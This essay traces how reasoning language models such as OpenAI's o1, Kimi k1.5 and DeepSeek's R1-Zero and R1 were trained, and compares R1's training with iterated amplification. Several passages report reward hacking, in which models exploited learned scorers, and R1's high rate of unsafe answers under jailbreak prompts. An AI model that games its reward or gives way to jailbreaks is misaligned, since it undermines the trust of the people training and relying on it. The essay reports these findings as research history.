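OpenAI left out most of what an engineer would need to repeat the work. OpenAI (2024) described the training in a few paragraphs of the system card, a safety report that accompanied the release, covering reinforcement learning and three kinds of data: public, licensed and custom-made. Across both documents, OpenAI did not name the algorithm, explain what earned a reward, or disclose whether it had used tree search or process rewards.

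Users of o1 saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full version, including "competitive advantage" and wanting to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. Such monitoring meant not training the model to make its chain of thought comply with policies or please users. This was only a weak hint about how o1 was rewarded, because a lab could follow the same rule and still reward each step for being mathematically correct.

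Compared with the work published before September 2024, the announcement contained one important new fact.

| Part of the method | In OpenAI's announcement | In earlier published work |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on written reasoning | Yes | DeepSeekMath and others |
| Very large gains from doing much more of it | Yes, with charts | No |
| A reward from checking the final result | Not stated | STaR, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 |
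| Training without process rewards | Not stated | STaR, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 |
| GRPO | Not mentioned | DeepSeekMath |

### What outsiders guessed

Soon after o1's release, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tried to work out its method in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He guessed that OpenAI had used process rewards in training, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and that o1 searched while answering, by writing several candidates for each next step, rating them and continuing from the best.

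Lambert based this partly on o1-preview's price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, close to what Anthropic had charged for its large Claude 3 Opus at launch. He thought o1 was no bigger than GPT-4o, so the extra computation had to come from something other than model size. The smooth chart of accuracy against thinking time also suggested that OpenAI had a setting it could adjust, such as the number of candidates per step.

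OpenAI's own test results suggested the same thing. The company raised o1's AIME score to 93 percent by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function. For a programming olympiad, it sampled many programs and used a similar function to help choose which 50 to submit. These methods were added for particular tests, but a reader could easily take them as clues to how o1 itself worked.

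Other people made similar guesses. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning written by people, and connected this with the company's 2023 work on process supervision. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trying to replicate o1 used tree search to generate examples of long reasoning, including mistakes and corrections, then trained a model to imitate them.

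By late 2024, the computer scientist Sasha Rush had narrowed the possibilities to four in a lecture:

- **Guess and check:** the model tries many solutions and learns from those that pass a test.
- **Process rewards:** a second model scores the steps.
- **Search:** a program explores a tree of partial solutions, as AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, does with moves.
- **Learning to correct:** the model trains on reasoning in which a mistake leads to a repair.

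*o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, weighed four hypotheses about how o1 worked. It favored the view that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to search within its chain of thought, and that o1 used no explicit search algorithm when answering.

Lambert changed his mind after watching Rush's lecture. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, published in Interconnects in early December, he argued that OpenAI might have used only reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. He then had to explain how OpenAI could have plotted accuracy against thinking time without a way to set the thinking time. He suggested that OpenAI could have asked the model the same questions many times, sorted the answers by length, and plotted the accuracy of each group. The lengths would have varied naturally, but the plot could look like the result of a controlled experiment.

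Even then, Lambert supposed that OpenAI used other language models to find where a chain of thought had gone wrong and to write a better next step. The method DeepSeek published a month later was different.

One reader replied that he had guessed correctly in September by taking OpenAI literally. The company had called o1 a model rather than a system, and each published sample was a single line of reasoning with no parallel branches. He then changed his mind because of Lambert's early posts. The announcement contained some evidence for the simple answer, but Lambert, who was himself training models on outcome rewards, took nearly three months to consider it seriously.

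That is good evidence that OpenAI hadn't revealed how it trained o1. It is weaker evidence about the training itself, because OpenAI did not publish the method and some of the more elaborate guesses may describe part of it. R1 later showed that another lab could get similar results without process rewards or tree search, but this couldn't establish whether OpenAI had used them.

### Copying the answers instead

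In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, the Shanghai group (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) took a shortcut by training a model to imitate solutions written by OpenAI's o1 models. They began with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it first on ordinary solutions that another model had rewritten to be longer and more detailed, then on tens of thousands of long solutions from the o1 models. Because OpenAI hid the original reasoning, they had to obtain the o1 solutions by careful prompting.

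The resulting model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's series. It roughly matched o1-preview, even though its developers used no reinforcement learning in the last two stages and didn't know how OpenAI had trained its models.

Huang and colleagues published the result partly as a warning. They wrote that other groups were doing the same thing without admitting it, and that students who learned to copy a stronger model would not learn to invent methods of their own. Because of their experiment, a good score from a new reasoning model in late 2024 is hard to interpret. It could mean that the model's makers had found a way to train reasoning or that they had copied someone else's model. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of copying, but this experiment doesn't show whether it did.

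### Where o1 came from

OpenAI's staff have described o1's origins only in general terms. Lambert's December post quotes one of them explaining that the obvious way to train a model to reason is to have people write out their thinking and train on that. This person said the team's "Aha!" moment came when they saw that a model could do even better if reinforcement learning trained it to produce and improve its own chains of thought, and that they could scale this up.

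This statement revealed more than anything in the system card. Competitors learned from it that they didn't need a large collection of human reasoning, which many outsiders still thought was essential. But it didn't specify whether the reward came from the final answer, the steps or both.

Sequoia Capital interviewed three of OpenAI's researchers, Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya and Hunter Lightman, and asked whether they had been confident that o1 would work. Brown said the direction had seemed promising, but the path had never been clear and years of earlier research had not succeeded. Lightman had been less sure than Brown, and became convinced when he read the model's outputs and saw it approaching problems in a new way.

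Lightman also links o1 to alignment research. He was the first author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI had presented as good news for alignment. OpenAI lists him as a foundational contributor to o1, along with three of his coauthors on that paper, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever and Jan Leike had together led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

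People who had worked on process supervision helped to make o1, but that doesn't show that o1 used process supervision or anything from amplification. Lightman and his coauthors were trying to improve mathematical reasoning as well as safety, and they could have applied their experience with math problems and answer checking to o1 without using process rewards.

Still, it suggests an indirect route from alignment research to R1. Work with an alignment motive may have helped OpenAI build o1, and o1 may have encouraged DeepSeek to build R1. If so, DeepSeek mainly learned from o1 that reinforcement learning on chains of thought could produce large gains, and did not get overseers, subquestions or step labels this way.

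### The other projects

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, presented a new model to journalists on November 16, 2024. His Beijing company makes the chatbot Kimi. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* described a change of emphasis from adding computing power and parameters to improving reasoning through reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek announced R1-Lite-Preview four days later, ten weeks after o1. DeepSeek (2024) promised to release the model openly, let users read its chain of thought as it worked, and published a chart of its AIME scores rising as its reasoning got longer. According to the company's figures in *Reasoning Revealed*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, R1-Lite-Preview scored 52.5 percent on AIME, against 44.6 percent for o1-preview, and 91.6 percent on the competition problems in MATH, against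 85.5 percent. It beat every other model in the comparison on three of six tests.

DeepSeek published neither a model card for R1-Lite-Preview nor a detailed account of its training, as Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* reported. The release therefore shows that DeepSeek could make a strong reasoning model by November 20, but not how it did so or when the project began. Ten weeks would be very fast for a team starting from nothing, but DeepSeek already had GRPO and had used it with a reward from a proof checker.

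The next day, Lambert and his colleagues at Ai2 released Tülu 3, a family of models, and published an account of how they trained them. They called the final stage "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In this stage, they used PPO to train the models on math problems and on instructions that a program could check, such as a required word count.

This stage modestly improved Tülu 3, a general-purpose chatbot. According to Interconnects, when the team ran the training for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought. Ai2 had the right kind of reward and an early sign of the behavior that would make R1 famous. Lambert called it "very weird" and wrote that the next step was to keep such training going while the model stayed coherent on a wider range of tasks.

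This near miss shows that, besides choosing a reward, a team had to believe a much longer run would be worthwhile and have a strong enough base model and enough computing power to try it.

Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview a week after Tülu 3. Anyone could download the model, but the team published almost nothing about its training. The team first described using outcome rewards from an answer checker and from running code when it released a successor in March 2025. R1 had been public for six weeks by then, so that description can't establish what the team had worked out in November.

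### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot's report on Kimi k1.5 is the most useful evidence from this period outside DeepSeek, because it explains the method and the reasons for it. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi hard against the full-blooded version o1 of multimodal* (2025) reports that Moonshot had released a mathematics model, k0-math, in November and k1 in December. Kimi k1.5 came out on January 20, 2025, the same day as R1 (as the blogger morluto notes), so neither team could have taken its method from the other's paper.

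*Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Moonshot's researchers used no tree search, value model or process rewards. The model scored 77.5 percent on AIME, compared with 50.0 percent for QwQ-32B-Preview.

The researchers argued for leaving out tree search. A search program records partial solutions and how promising each one looks, all of which can be written as text. A model that can handle a long enough text can therefore try an idea, judge it, abandon it and go back, all within one chain of thought. Researchers can train the model to do this, with the length of the chain taking the place of the number of branches explored in a search.

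They argued against a value model because it would discourage mistakes that a model could learn to recover from. Suppose a model takes a wrong step halfway through a problem. An accurate value model predicts a lower reward than it would after a correct step, so training discourages the wrong step. But if the model notices the error, recovers and gets the right answer, it has practiced something it will need on harder problems. A reward for the final answer reinforces the whole sequence, including the recovery.

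The same reasoning turns part of the case for process rewards into a case against them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* treated wrong steps as errors for the reward model to catch, but Moonshot's researchers thought a wrong step could be part of a successful search.

Moonshot's method also resembled DeepSeek's in comparing each answer's reward with the average for its group, as GRPO does. But before reinforcement learning, Moonshot's researchers trained the model on a small set of long reasoning examples, a stage DeepSeek skipped for R1-Zero. They also differed from DeepSeek in penalizing unnecessary length and in using a language model to decide whether a mathematical answer matched the stored one. A correct answer can take more than one form; for example, a² − 4 is the same as (a + 2)(a − 2).

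*Kimi k1.5* cites OpenAI's work on o1. The paper justifies its approach but doesn't record how the research unfolded, so Moonshot's researchers may have worked out the argument before their experiments or after seeing which ones succeeded.

| Date | Release | What its makers disclosed about training |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought; no algorithm or reward |
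| November 20, 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek) | Very little |
| November 21, 2024 | Tülu 3 (Ai2) | Outcome rewards, PPO, data and code |
| November 28, 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | Very little |
| January 20, 2025 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | Outcome rewards, the algorithm and the reasons for both |
| January 20, 2025 | R1-Zero and R1 (DeepSeek) | Outcome rewards for reasoning, GRPO and the stages of training |

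### DeepSeek's own account

A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a statement of contributions. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and rule-based rewards for mathematics, and wrote the first implementation of GRPO, which Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu then refined. Wang and Daya Guo together showed that reinforcement learning with outcome rewards leads a model to produce long chains of thought. The statement gives them equal credit for creating R1-Zero and describes their work as the foundation for R1.

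Wang, one of the two people who showed that outcome rewards were enough, had previously worked on process rewards. He was first author on Math-Shepherd, a 2023 project that generated process rewards automatically, without paying people to label steps. He also coauthored DeepSeekMath, in which process supervision did better than outcome supervision.

DeepSeek's researchers also tried process reward models and tree search, the two techniques that outsiders most often attributed to o1, and listed both among their unsuccessful attempts. They would have had less reason to try either if OpenAI's announcement had revealed o1's method. But the paper doesn't date the attempts, and some may have come before September 2024.

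The statement assigns credit within DeepSeek, so it leaves out influences from elsewhere. In the original version of the paper, DeepSeek acknowledged OpenAI's influence more openly. The introduction, which Chiao translated into Chinese on a personal blog, credited the o1 series with being the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought when answering, and described how to do this effectively as an open question. That seems a fair description of the situation after September 2024, when the effect was widely known but only OpenAI knew how it had produced it.

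### How much did the announcement give away?

On January 28, 2025, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek in a post on X. He wrote that its paper showed the company had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1, so he could compare the two methods. He also had little to gain by conceding that a competitor had found the ideas on its own.

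However, Chen was less able to judge whether DeepSeek had developed its methods independently. A paper can show that two methods match, but not what the researchers had read or guessed while developing theirs. He presumably meant that DeepSeek hadn't obtained OpenAI's unpublished methods, but it could still have learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked. Chen also referred to "some of" the ideas without specifying which.

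Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 was less interesting as an innovation than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, and that it essentially replicated OpenAI's work on o1. He argued that several companies could now produce such models because this kind of training was at an early stage and still cheap for anyone with a strong base model. He counted Anthropic among the companies that had found reinforcement learning effective on tasks with measurable results.

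Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's originality. But he had also co-written the 2018 amplification paper with two others. His essay explained R1 entirely in terms of o1, base models and computing power, and didn't mention any connection with amplification.

Chen and Amodei agree more than they seem to, because Chen was talking about where DeepSeek got its techniques and Amodei was talking about whether the result was new. A team can work out for itself how to do something it already knows is possible.

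The knowledge that this kind of training could work may have been the most valuable thing in OpenAI's announcement. Suppose a large training run costs $1 million and would be worth $5 million if it succeeded. A lab that sees a 10 percent chance of success expects a return of $500,000, so it shouldn't start. After another company reports success, the lab might raise its estimate to 80 percent. The expected return becomes $4 million, even though the lab has learned nothing about the method. The lab also has a reason to persist if its first attempts fail.

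Irpan (2024) described the effect on researchers more bluntly in *Late o1 thoughts*, a blog post from December 4, writing that anyone who believed in scaling and had not "already poked at this after o1's release" was "not a serious person." He was discussing the broad idea of spending more computation on each answer, rather than outcome rewards in particular, but his remark shows that researchers took the release as a strong signal.

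DeepSeek's earlier results support this view. In February 2024, its researchers doubted that reinforcement learning improved a model's fundamental abilities, and the gains they reported in August were small. Those results alone would have made it hard for anyone at DeepSeek to justify a much larger run, but OpenAI's charts were a good argument for one.

The objection is that DeepSeek was already heading this way. By August 2024, its researchers had replaced a reward model with a direct check and seen what they took to be a real gain in ability. They might have scaled the method up even without o1, perhaps more slowly. The public record can't settle this because it doesn't give a date for the experiment in which Wang and Guo first saw long chains of thought emerge. If that was before September 12, the o1 announcement could at most have confirmed what they already knew, but if it was in October,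 the announcement may well have been why they were looking.

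## January 2025: how R1-Zero and R1 were trained, and which amplification ingredients they used

DeepSeek's researchers have described the training in detail, though it is unclear when they first saw long chains of thought emerge. DeepSeek released R1 and a more experimental model, R1-Zero, on January 20, 2025, with a fairly short paper. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September, and a January 2026 revision adds long supplements on the data, settings and failed attempts. Readers can use these documents to check both models' training for the four ingredients of iterated amplification: a human overseer, explicit task decomposition, supervision of steps, and learning from an amplified version of the model itself.

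R1-Zero is a cleaner test than R1 because its engineers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek also trained R1, the product it offered to the public, using examples that people had helped to write and rewards for being helpful and harmless.

### One step of R1-Zero's training

The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A base model only continues text, so they had to present each question as the beginning of a document that an answer would complete. They wrote a short template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant that first thinks the problem through and then answers, with markers around each part. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, they left out any advice on how to think, such as checking earlier steps or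 trying a particular strategy, to see what the training would produce without it.

Each training step went as follows:

1. The training software picked 32 questions and put each one into the template.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, or 512 in all.
3. A program checked every answer against a stored result or a set of test cases.
4. GRPO compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question and adjusted the network.

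The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers. In *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), a post in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert judged that the accuracy reward produced most of the improvement and that the format reward was a guardrail.

DeepSeek's researchers didn't use a neural network to score R1-Zero's answers or reasoning steps. They had found that over a long training run, a model may learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes instead of improving at the task, a problem called reward hacking. An exact match with a stored answer is much harder to exploit.

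The run lasted 10,400 steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. It took roughly 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek put the rental cost at $202,000, excluding the far larger cost of making the base model. Lambert was struck by the number of steps. His team had normally trained Tülu 3 for hundreds of steps, and had trained the biggest models it was about to release for only about 50.

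DeepSeek's engineers also loosened a usual restraint, GRPO's penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model, by replacing that copy with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed, but not how far it could eventually move from the base model.

### What changed over 10,400 steps

During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, or from about 5 of 30 problems to about 23. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the final score to 86.7 percent. The January 2025 paper had reported a single-answer score of 71.0 percent, a little below the 74.4 percent that OpenAI reported for o1 in September 2024.

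The model improved mostly on the harder problems in MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. The model soon got 90 to 95 percent right on the three easiest levels and stayed there. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent over the run.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward favored length. Longer answers were more often right, so training made them more likely. The engineers had some influence over length through a cap on answers, which was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterward. Both length and accuracy jumped when they raised the cap.

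To measure changes in how the model reasoned, three people listed words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "however" and "verify". By the end of training, the model used these words five to seven times as often. "Wait" was almost absent early on, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more common after step 8,000. These counts are some evidence that the model learned to reflect more, but longer answers contain more words of every kind, and "wait" became common at about the time the engineers doubled the length limit.

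The best-known example comes from partway through the run. The model was asked to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squared both sides twice and got an equation with x⁴ in it. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again from the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as a sign that the model had learned to give itself more time by reconsidering its approach. Training rewarded this behavior only through the final answer.

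Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, warned against reading too much into such passages. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he pointed out that the training also rewards any tangents and dead ends on the way to a right answer. He doubted that the written reasoning matches a step-by-step solution inside the model. Even if he is right, the model's test scores still improved.

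R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed languages within an answer, and people found its reasoning hard to read. It scored 46.6 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, while the base model had scored 58.6 percent. Training had improved the abilities that the reward measured but weakened instruction following, which the reward did not measure.

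### The four stages of R1

To make a more usable model, DeepSeek's engineers went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it again in four stages.

**Cold start.** The engineers collected thousands of long reasoning examples, mostly by having R1-Zero attempt problems and keeping the attempts that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked its output. The engineers trained the base model to imitate these examples before any reinforcement learning.

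DeepSeek wanted the reasoning to start with understanding the problem, to include reflection and checking, and to use the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 used "I" more often. DeepSeek says that users find this more engaging, but acknowledges that it may lead them to trust the model too much. It attributes R1's vivid style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics."

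**Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** The engineers repeated R1-Zero's training method from this new starting point. They added a reward based on the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek still used it because people preferred the result.

In the third stage, the engineers ran supervised training on about 800,000 samples, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base instead of continuing with the model from the second stage. To produce about 600,000 of the samples, the second-stage model wrote several answers to each of many reasoning questions, and the engineers kept only the correct ones. For some questions that a simple program couldn't mark, DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chatbot, compared the answer with a reference. The other 200,000 samples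 covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks.

The last stage of R1's training applied reinforcement learning to both reasoning and general questions. Programs still checked the reasoning answers, while two reward models scored the general ones for helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper describes these reward models as a way to capture human preferences, but the helpfulness model learned from comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, which was instructed to write its own answer before choosing the better of two others. Human preferences therefore reached the helpfulness model only indirectly, through what DeepSeek-V3 had learned about them.

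DeepSeek used these preference rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking. In one experiment, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. AIME tests mathematics, and the second column gives results on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. AlpacaEval measures how often another language model rates the tested model's answer above a standard one, corrected for answer length. All figures are percentages.

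| Model | AIME 2024 | Hard programming problems | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 17.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0 | 23.2 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 30.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After the 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 33.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 34.4 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1's training started again from the base model rather than continuing from R1-Zero. Imitating a few thousand cleaned-up examples brought the base model to 59.0 on AIME, much of the way to R1-Zero's 77.9, and reinforcement learning then closed most of the remaining gap.

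The stages DeepSeek added to the basic recipe made little difference to the final result in mathematics. R1 beat R1-Zero by 1.9 points on AIME but did worse on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad (78.8 percent against 88.1). It also did worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5 percent against 75.8). The largest gains were in following instructions and pleasing users, but R1 also improved at programming. It solved twice as large a share of the hard programming problems, and its rating on the contest site Codeforces rose from 1,444 to 2,029, above 96.3 percent of human competitors.

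The finished R1 roughly matched the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024, which scored 79.2 percent on the 2024 AIME. The training data might have included some discussion of that exam, so DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 exam, which took place after R1's training. R1 averaged 11.3 of 15 problems and o1 averaged 12.0, so memorized answers can't explain most of R1's score.

R1 also learned to reason at greater length on harder questions. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it averaged 8,793 tokens per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on the easier problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For a sum like 1 + 1, it typically used fewer than 100.

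### Two methods that DeepSeek gave up

DeepSeek's researchers also tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search, which are more elaborate methods. Either would have brought the training closer to iterated amplification.

With process reward models, the researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder still to judge whether a step was correct. Models may label steps badly, and paying people to label them would be too slow and expensive for a large run. They also argued that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which then requires retraining the scorer. They found process reward models good at picking the best of several finished answers or guiding a search, but not good enough to justify the extra computation in a long training run.

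Process supervision had performed better in DeepSeekMath, but that test used a model with only 1.3 billion parameters. A far larger model trained for thousands of steps has much more opportunity to exploit a scorer's mistakes. It is also less obvious where one reasoning step ends in a chain of thought that runs to thousands of tokens and sometimes backtracks.

Monte Carlo tree search explores a branching set of possibilities, spending more time on the branches that look promising. DeepSeek's researchers had the model mark off its reasoning steps with tags, so a search program could treat each step like a move in a board game. A value model estimated how promising each partial solution was. The researchers trained both models on the answers the search found, then searched again with the improved models.

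A language model can continue a sentence in far more ways than the few dozen legal moves in a chess position. The researchers limited how many continuations the tree search could explore from each point, and it sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value model to score every step, and they couldn't train one accurate enough for the training loop to keep improving the model. With a value model trained beforehand, tree search could still help a finished model answer questions.

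The tree search was the closest DeepSeek came to Christiano's scheme. It split answers into parts by design, and the model learned from a slower, stronger system that included it. But no person chose the parts, and DeepSeek named AlphaGo and AlphaZero as the inspiration. Process rewards have a stronger connection to alignment research. DeepSeek's paper cites the DeepMind and OpenAI studies of them, so its researchers knew of one method that alignment researchers had promoted, and they tried it but left it out.

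DeepSeek adds that these failures don't imply that either approach is incapable of producing a good reasoning model. That caution is fair, since DeepSeek published no scores for the failed attempts, and another team with a better value model or cleaner step labels might have succeeded. R1-Zero's success, rather than these failures, is the evidence that reasoning training can work without either method.

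### The human work that remained

DeepSeek's stated goal for R1-Zero was to develop reasoning "without any supervised data". This is accurate in that nobody gave the model worked solutions to imitate during the run, but people still contributed a great deal.

The largest contribution was the text that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on before the run, most of it written by people. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from it because they might overlap with test questions, which gives some idea of how much mathematics it contained. Such text contains much of what people know about solving problems, including the habit of splitting them into parts. Lambert suspected that the base model also needed to have seen at least a few examples of instructions and answers to follow the template.

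People had also written most of the questions and worked out the answers. DeepSeek lists 80,000 questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them generated by software. But the length of the run implies about 208,000 different questions. It had 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions counting repeats, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the list may describe the data for R1 rather than R1-Zero.

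Programming problems also need test cases, and contest sites often keep theirs private. For more than 7,600 contest problems, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated tests. The engineers discarded tests that rejected known correct solutions, then chose from the rest tests that rejected known wrong ones. People also wrote the template, the rules for checking answers and the settings for the run.

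R1-Zero didn't need less human work than amplification would have, at least by any obvious count. The 2018 amplification experiments needed at most 24,000 queries to the stand-in for the overseer on each task, while R1-Zero needed at least 80,000 questions with answers. For R1-Zero, people solved problems before the training loop began, whereas in amplification they show how to divide problems during the loop.

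This also limits where the method applies, because somebody has to know the answer to each training question or have a way to test proposed answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the data because they were hard to check. Christiano and colleagues had set aside the kind of problem R1-Zero succeeded on, because they considered it "trivial" to generate a training signal for goals that a program can evaluate.

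### Checking for amplification's ingredients

The table compares the two models with the original proposal. It lists separately two features that were implicit in the earlier list of four: the use of separate copies of the model and the lack of any outside measure of success.

| Ingredient | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human overseer who directs the work and supplies the goal | Absent | Absent, though people rewrote and checked examples |
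| Explicit task decomposition | Absent | Absent |
| Separate copies of the model answering subquestions | Absent | Absent |
| Supervision of steps | Absent | No scores for steps, but examples of how a whole chain of thought should read |
| Learning from an amplified version of itself | Only in a loose sense | Present in the form used by expert iteration |
| No outside measure of success | Absent, since an answer key supplies one | Absent for reasoning; partly present for general questions |

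R1-Zero learned from an amplified version of itself only if you define amplification loosely. Suppose the model has a 15 percent chance of solving a problem. In 16 independent attempts, it will get at least one right about 93 percent of the time, and a correct attempt can be identified with the answer key. The model with repeated attempts and the key is much stronger than the model alone, and training pushes the model toward that stronger system. But the extra strength comes from the repeated attempts and a stored answer rather than from a person working with copies of the model.

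R1 has a clearer version of the amplification loop. Its second stage produced a model that reasoned well, and the engineers then filtered that model's answers and trained the base model to imitate the correct ones. STaR and expert iteration had already used this approach. Unlike amplification, R1's training on reasoning questions relied on an external objective throughout.

The general questions in R1's last stage are a partial exception, because they had no answer key. DeepSeek-V3 judged which answers were more helpful after writing its own. This has a little in common with AI-assisted oversight, but no person took part in the individual judgments, and DeepSeek-V3 didn't divide the question among copies of itself. This stage also came after R1 had learned to reason, and it added only 1.7 points on AIME.

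In the fuller version of amplification, an overseer would also inspect the model's reasoning for anything suspicious. The nearest equivalent in R1 was the harmlessness reward, which covered the chain of thought as well as the final summary. It gave the whole response a single score, mainly to catch dangerous or offensive content, and didn't check whether each step was sound.

R1 also lacked the safety benefits that amplification was supposed to bring. Without the external filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 percent of the company's safety questions, compared with 17.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek added prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the rates rose to 85.9 percent for R1 and 36.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The two models differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, but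 it does show that a model can learn to reason very well without becoming safer.

### Decomposition inside a chain of thought

Someone who sees R1 as a form of amplification could reply that the table covers only what the engineers did and misses that the model itself breaks problems into parts. There is good evidence that it does. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a recurring pattern, found by reading R1's chains of thought by hand. R1 first restates the problem. It then enters what the paper calls a bloom cycle, usually the longest part, in which it divides the problem into subproblems and reaches a provisional answer. It may then reconsider this division, often to verify the answer, before committing to a final one.

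A small problem shows how this differs from amplification. How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5? A reasoning model might add the 333 multiples of 3 to the 200 multiples of 5, subtract the 66 multiples of 15 that it counted twice, and answer 467. The program compares only the final answer with the stored one and gives one point for a match, so a model that reached 467 by listing the numbers one at a time would get the same point.

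In amplification, an overseer would ask for the three counts, and three copies of the model would each answer one question without seeing the other two. The overseer would then combine the replies. If the overseer forgot to subtract the overlap, the model would learn to answer 533. In R1-Zero's training, dividing the problem was only one way the model could try to reach an answer that somebody had already worked out.

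The reply has some support in the 2018 paper. Christiano and his coauthors expected that a sophisticated enough model might even take over finding useful subquestions. They also wrote that the trained model would generally not follow the structure used in training, since it might learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. You therefore can't tell which method produced a model by looking for subproblems in its chain of thought, because a model trained by amplification might show none while one trained without it might show many. You have to look at where the training signal came from.

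Researchers can also impose decomposition without amplification. DeepSeek's paper cites least-to-most prompting, in which a prompt leads a model to split a hard problem into subquestions and solve them in order. The paper groups this with other techniques that rely on human knowledge of how to reason. DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero without human demonstrations of reasoning, because its researchers thought these could tie a model to human patterns of reasoning and keep it from finding better ones.

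*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes R1, not R1-Zero, so it is weaker evidence that decomposition emerged from rewards alone. DeepSeek trained R1 on examples that its staff had selected and rewritten to begin with understanding the problem and to include reflection and checking. The researchers later found a similar pattern in R1's reasoning. R1-Zero had no such examples, but its training data included a vast amount of human text in which people solve problems in parts. The reward may have made decomposition more common rather than created it.

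R1-Zero's training therefore shows that a model can learn to reason well on questions with checkable answers without anyone imposing a decomposition, supervising it or scoring its parts. Decomposition itself may still be necessary, because the model could use it whenever it helped.

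## January to summer 2025: the academic replications

R1-Zero was a single run by one company on a base model with 671 billion parameters, so its success might have depended on something peculiar to DeepSeek's model or engineering. DeepSeek released the finished models and described the method, but other teams had to write their own training code and collect their own questions. Within two months, several teams had used the same kind of training on much smaller models, and two had matched a result that DeepSeek had published.

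### Copying R1's answers

People used the word "reproduction" for two kinds of project. Some engineers collected chains of thought that R1 had written and trained another model to imitate them. Others gave a base model questions and rewarded it for correct final answers. Only the second kind tests whether the method works without overseers or imposed decomposition. Even if DeepSeek had used overseers to train R1, a student model could still have learned from R1's answers without any of its own.

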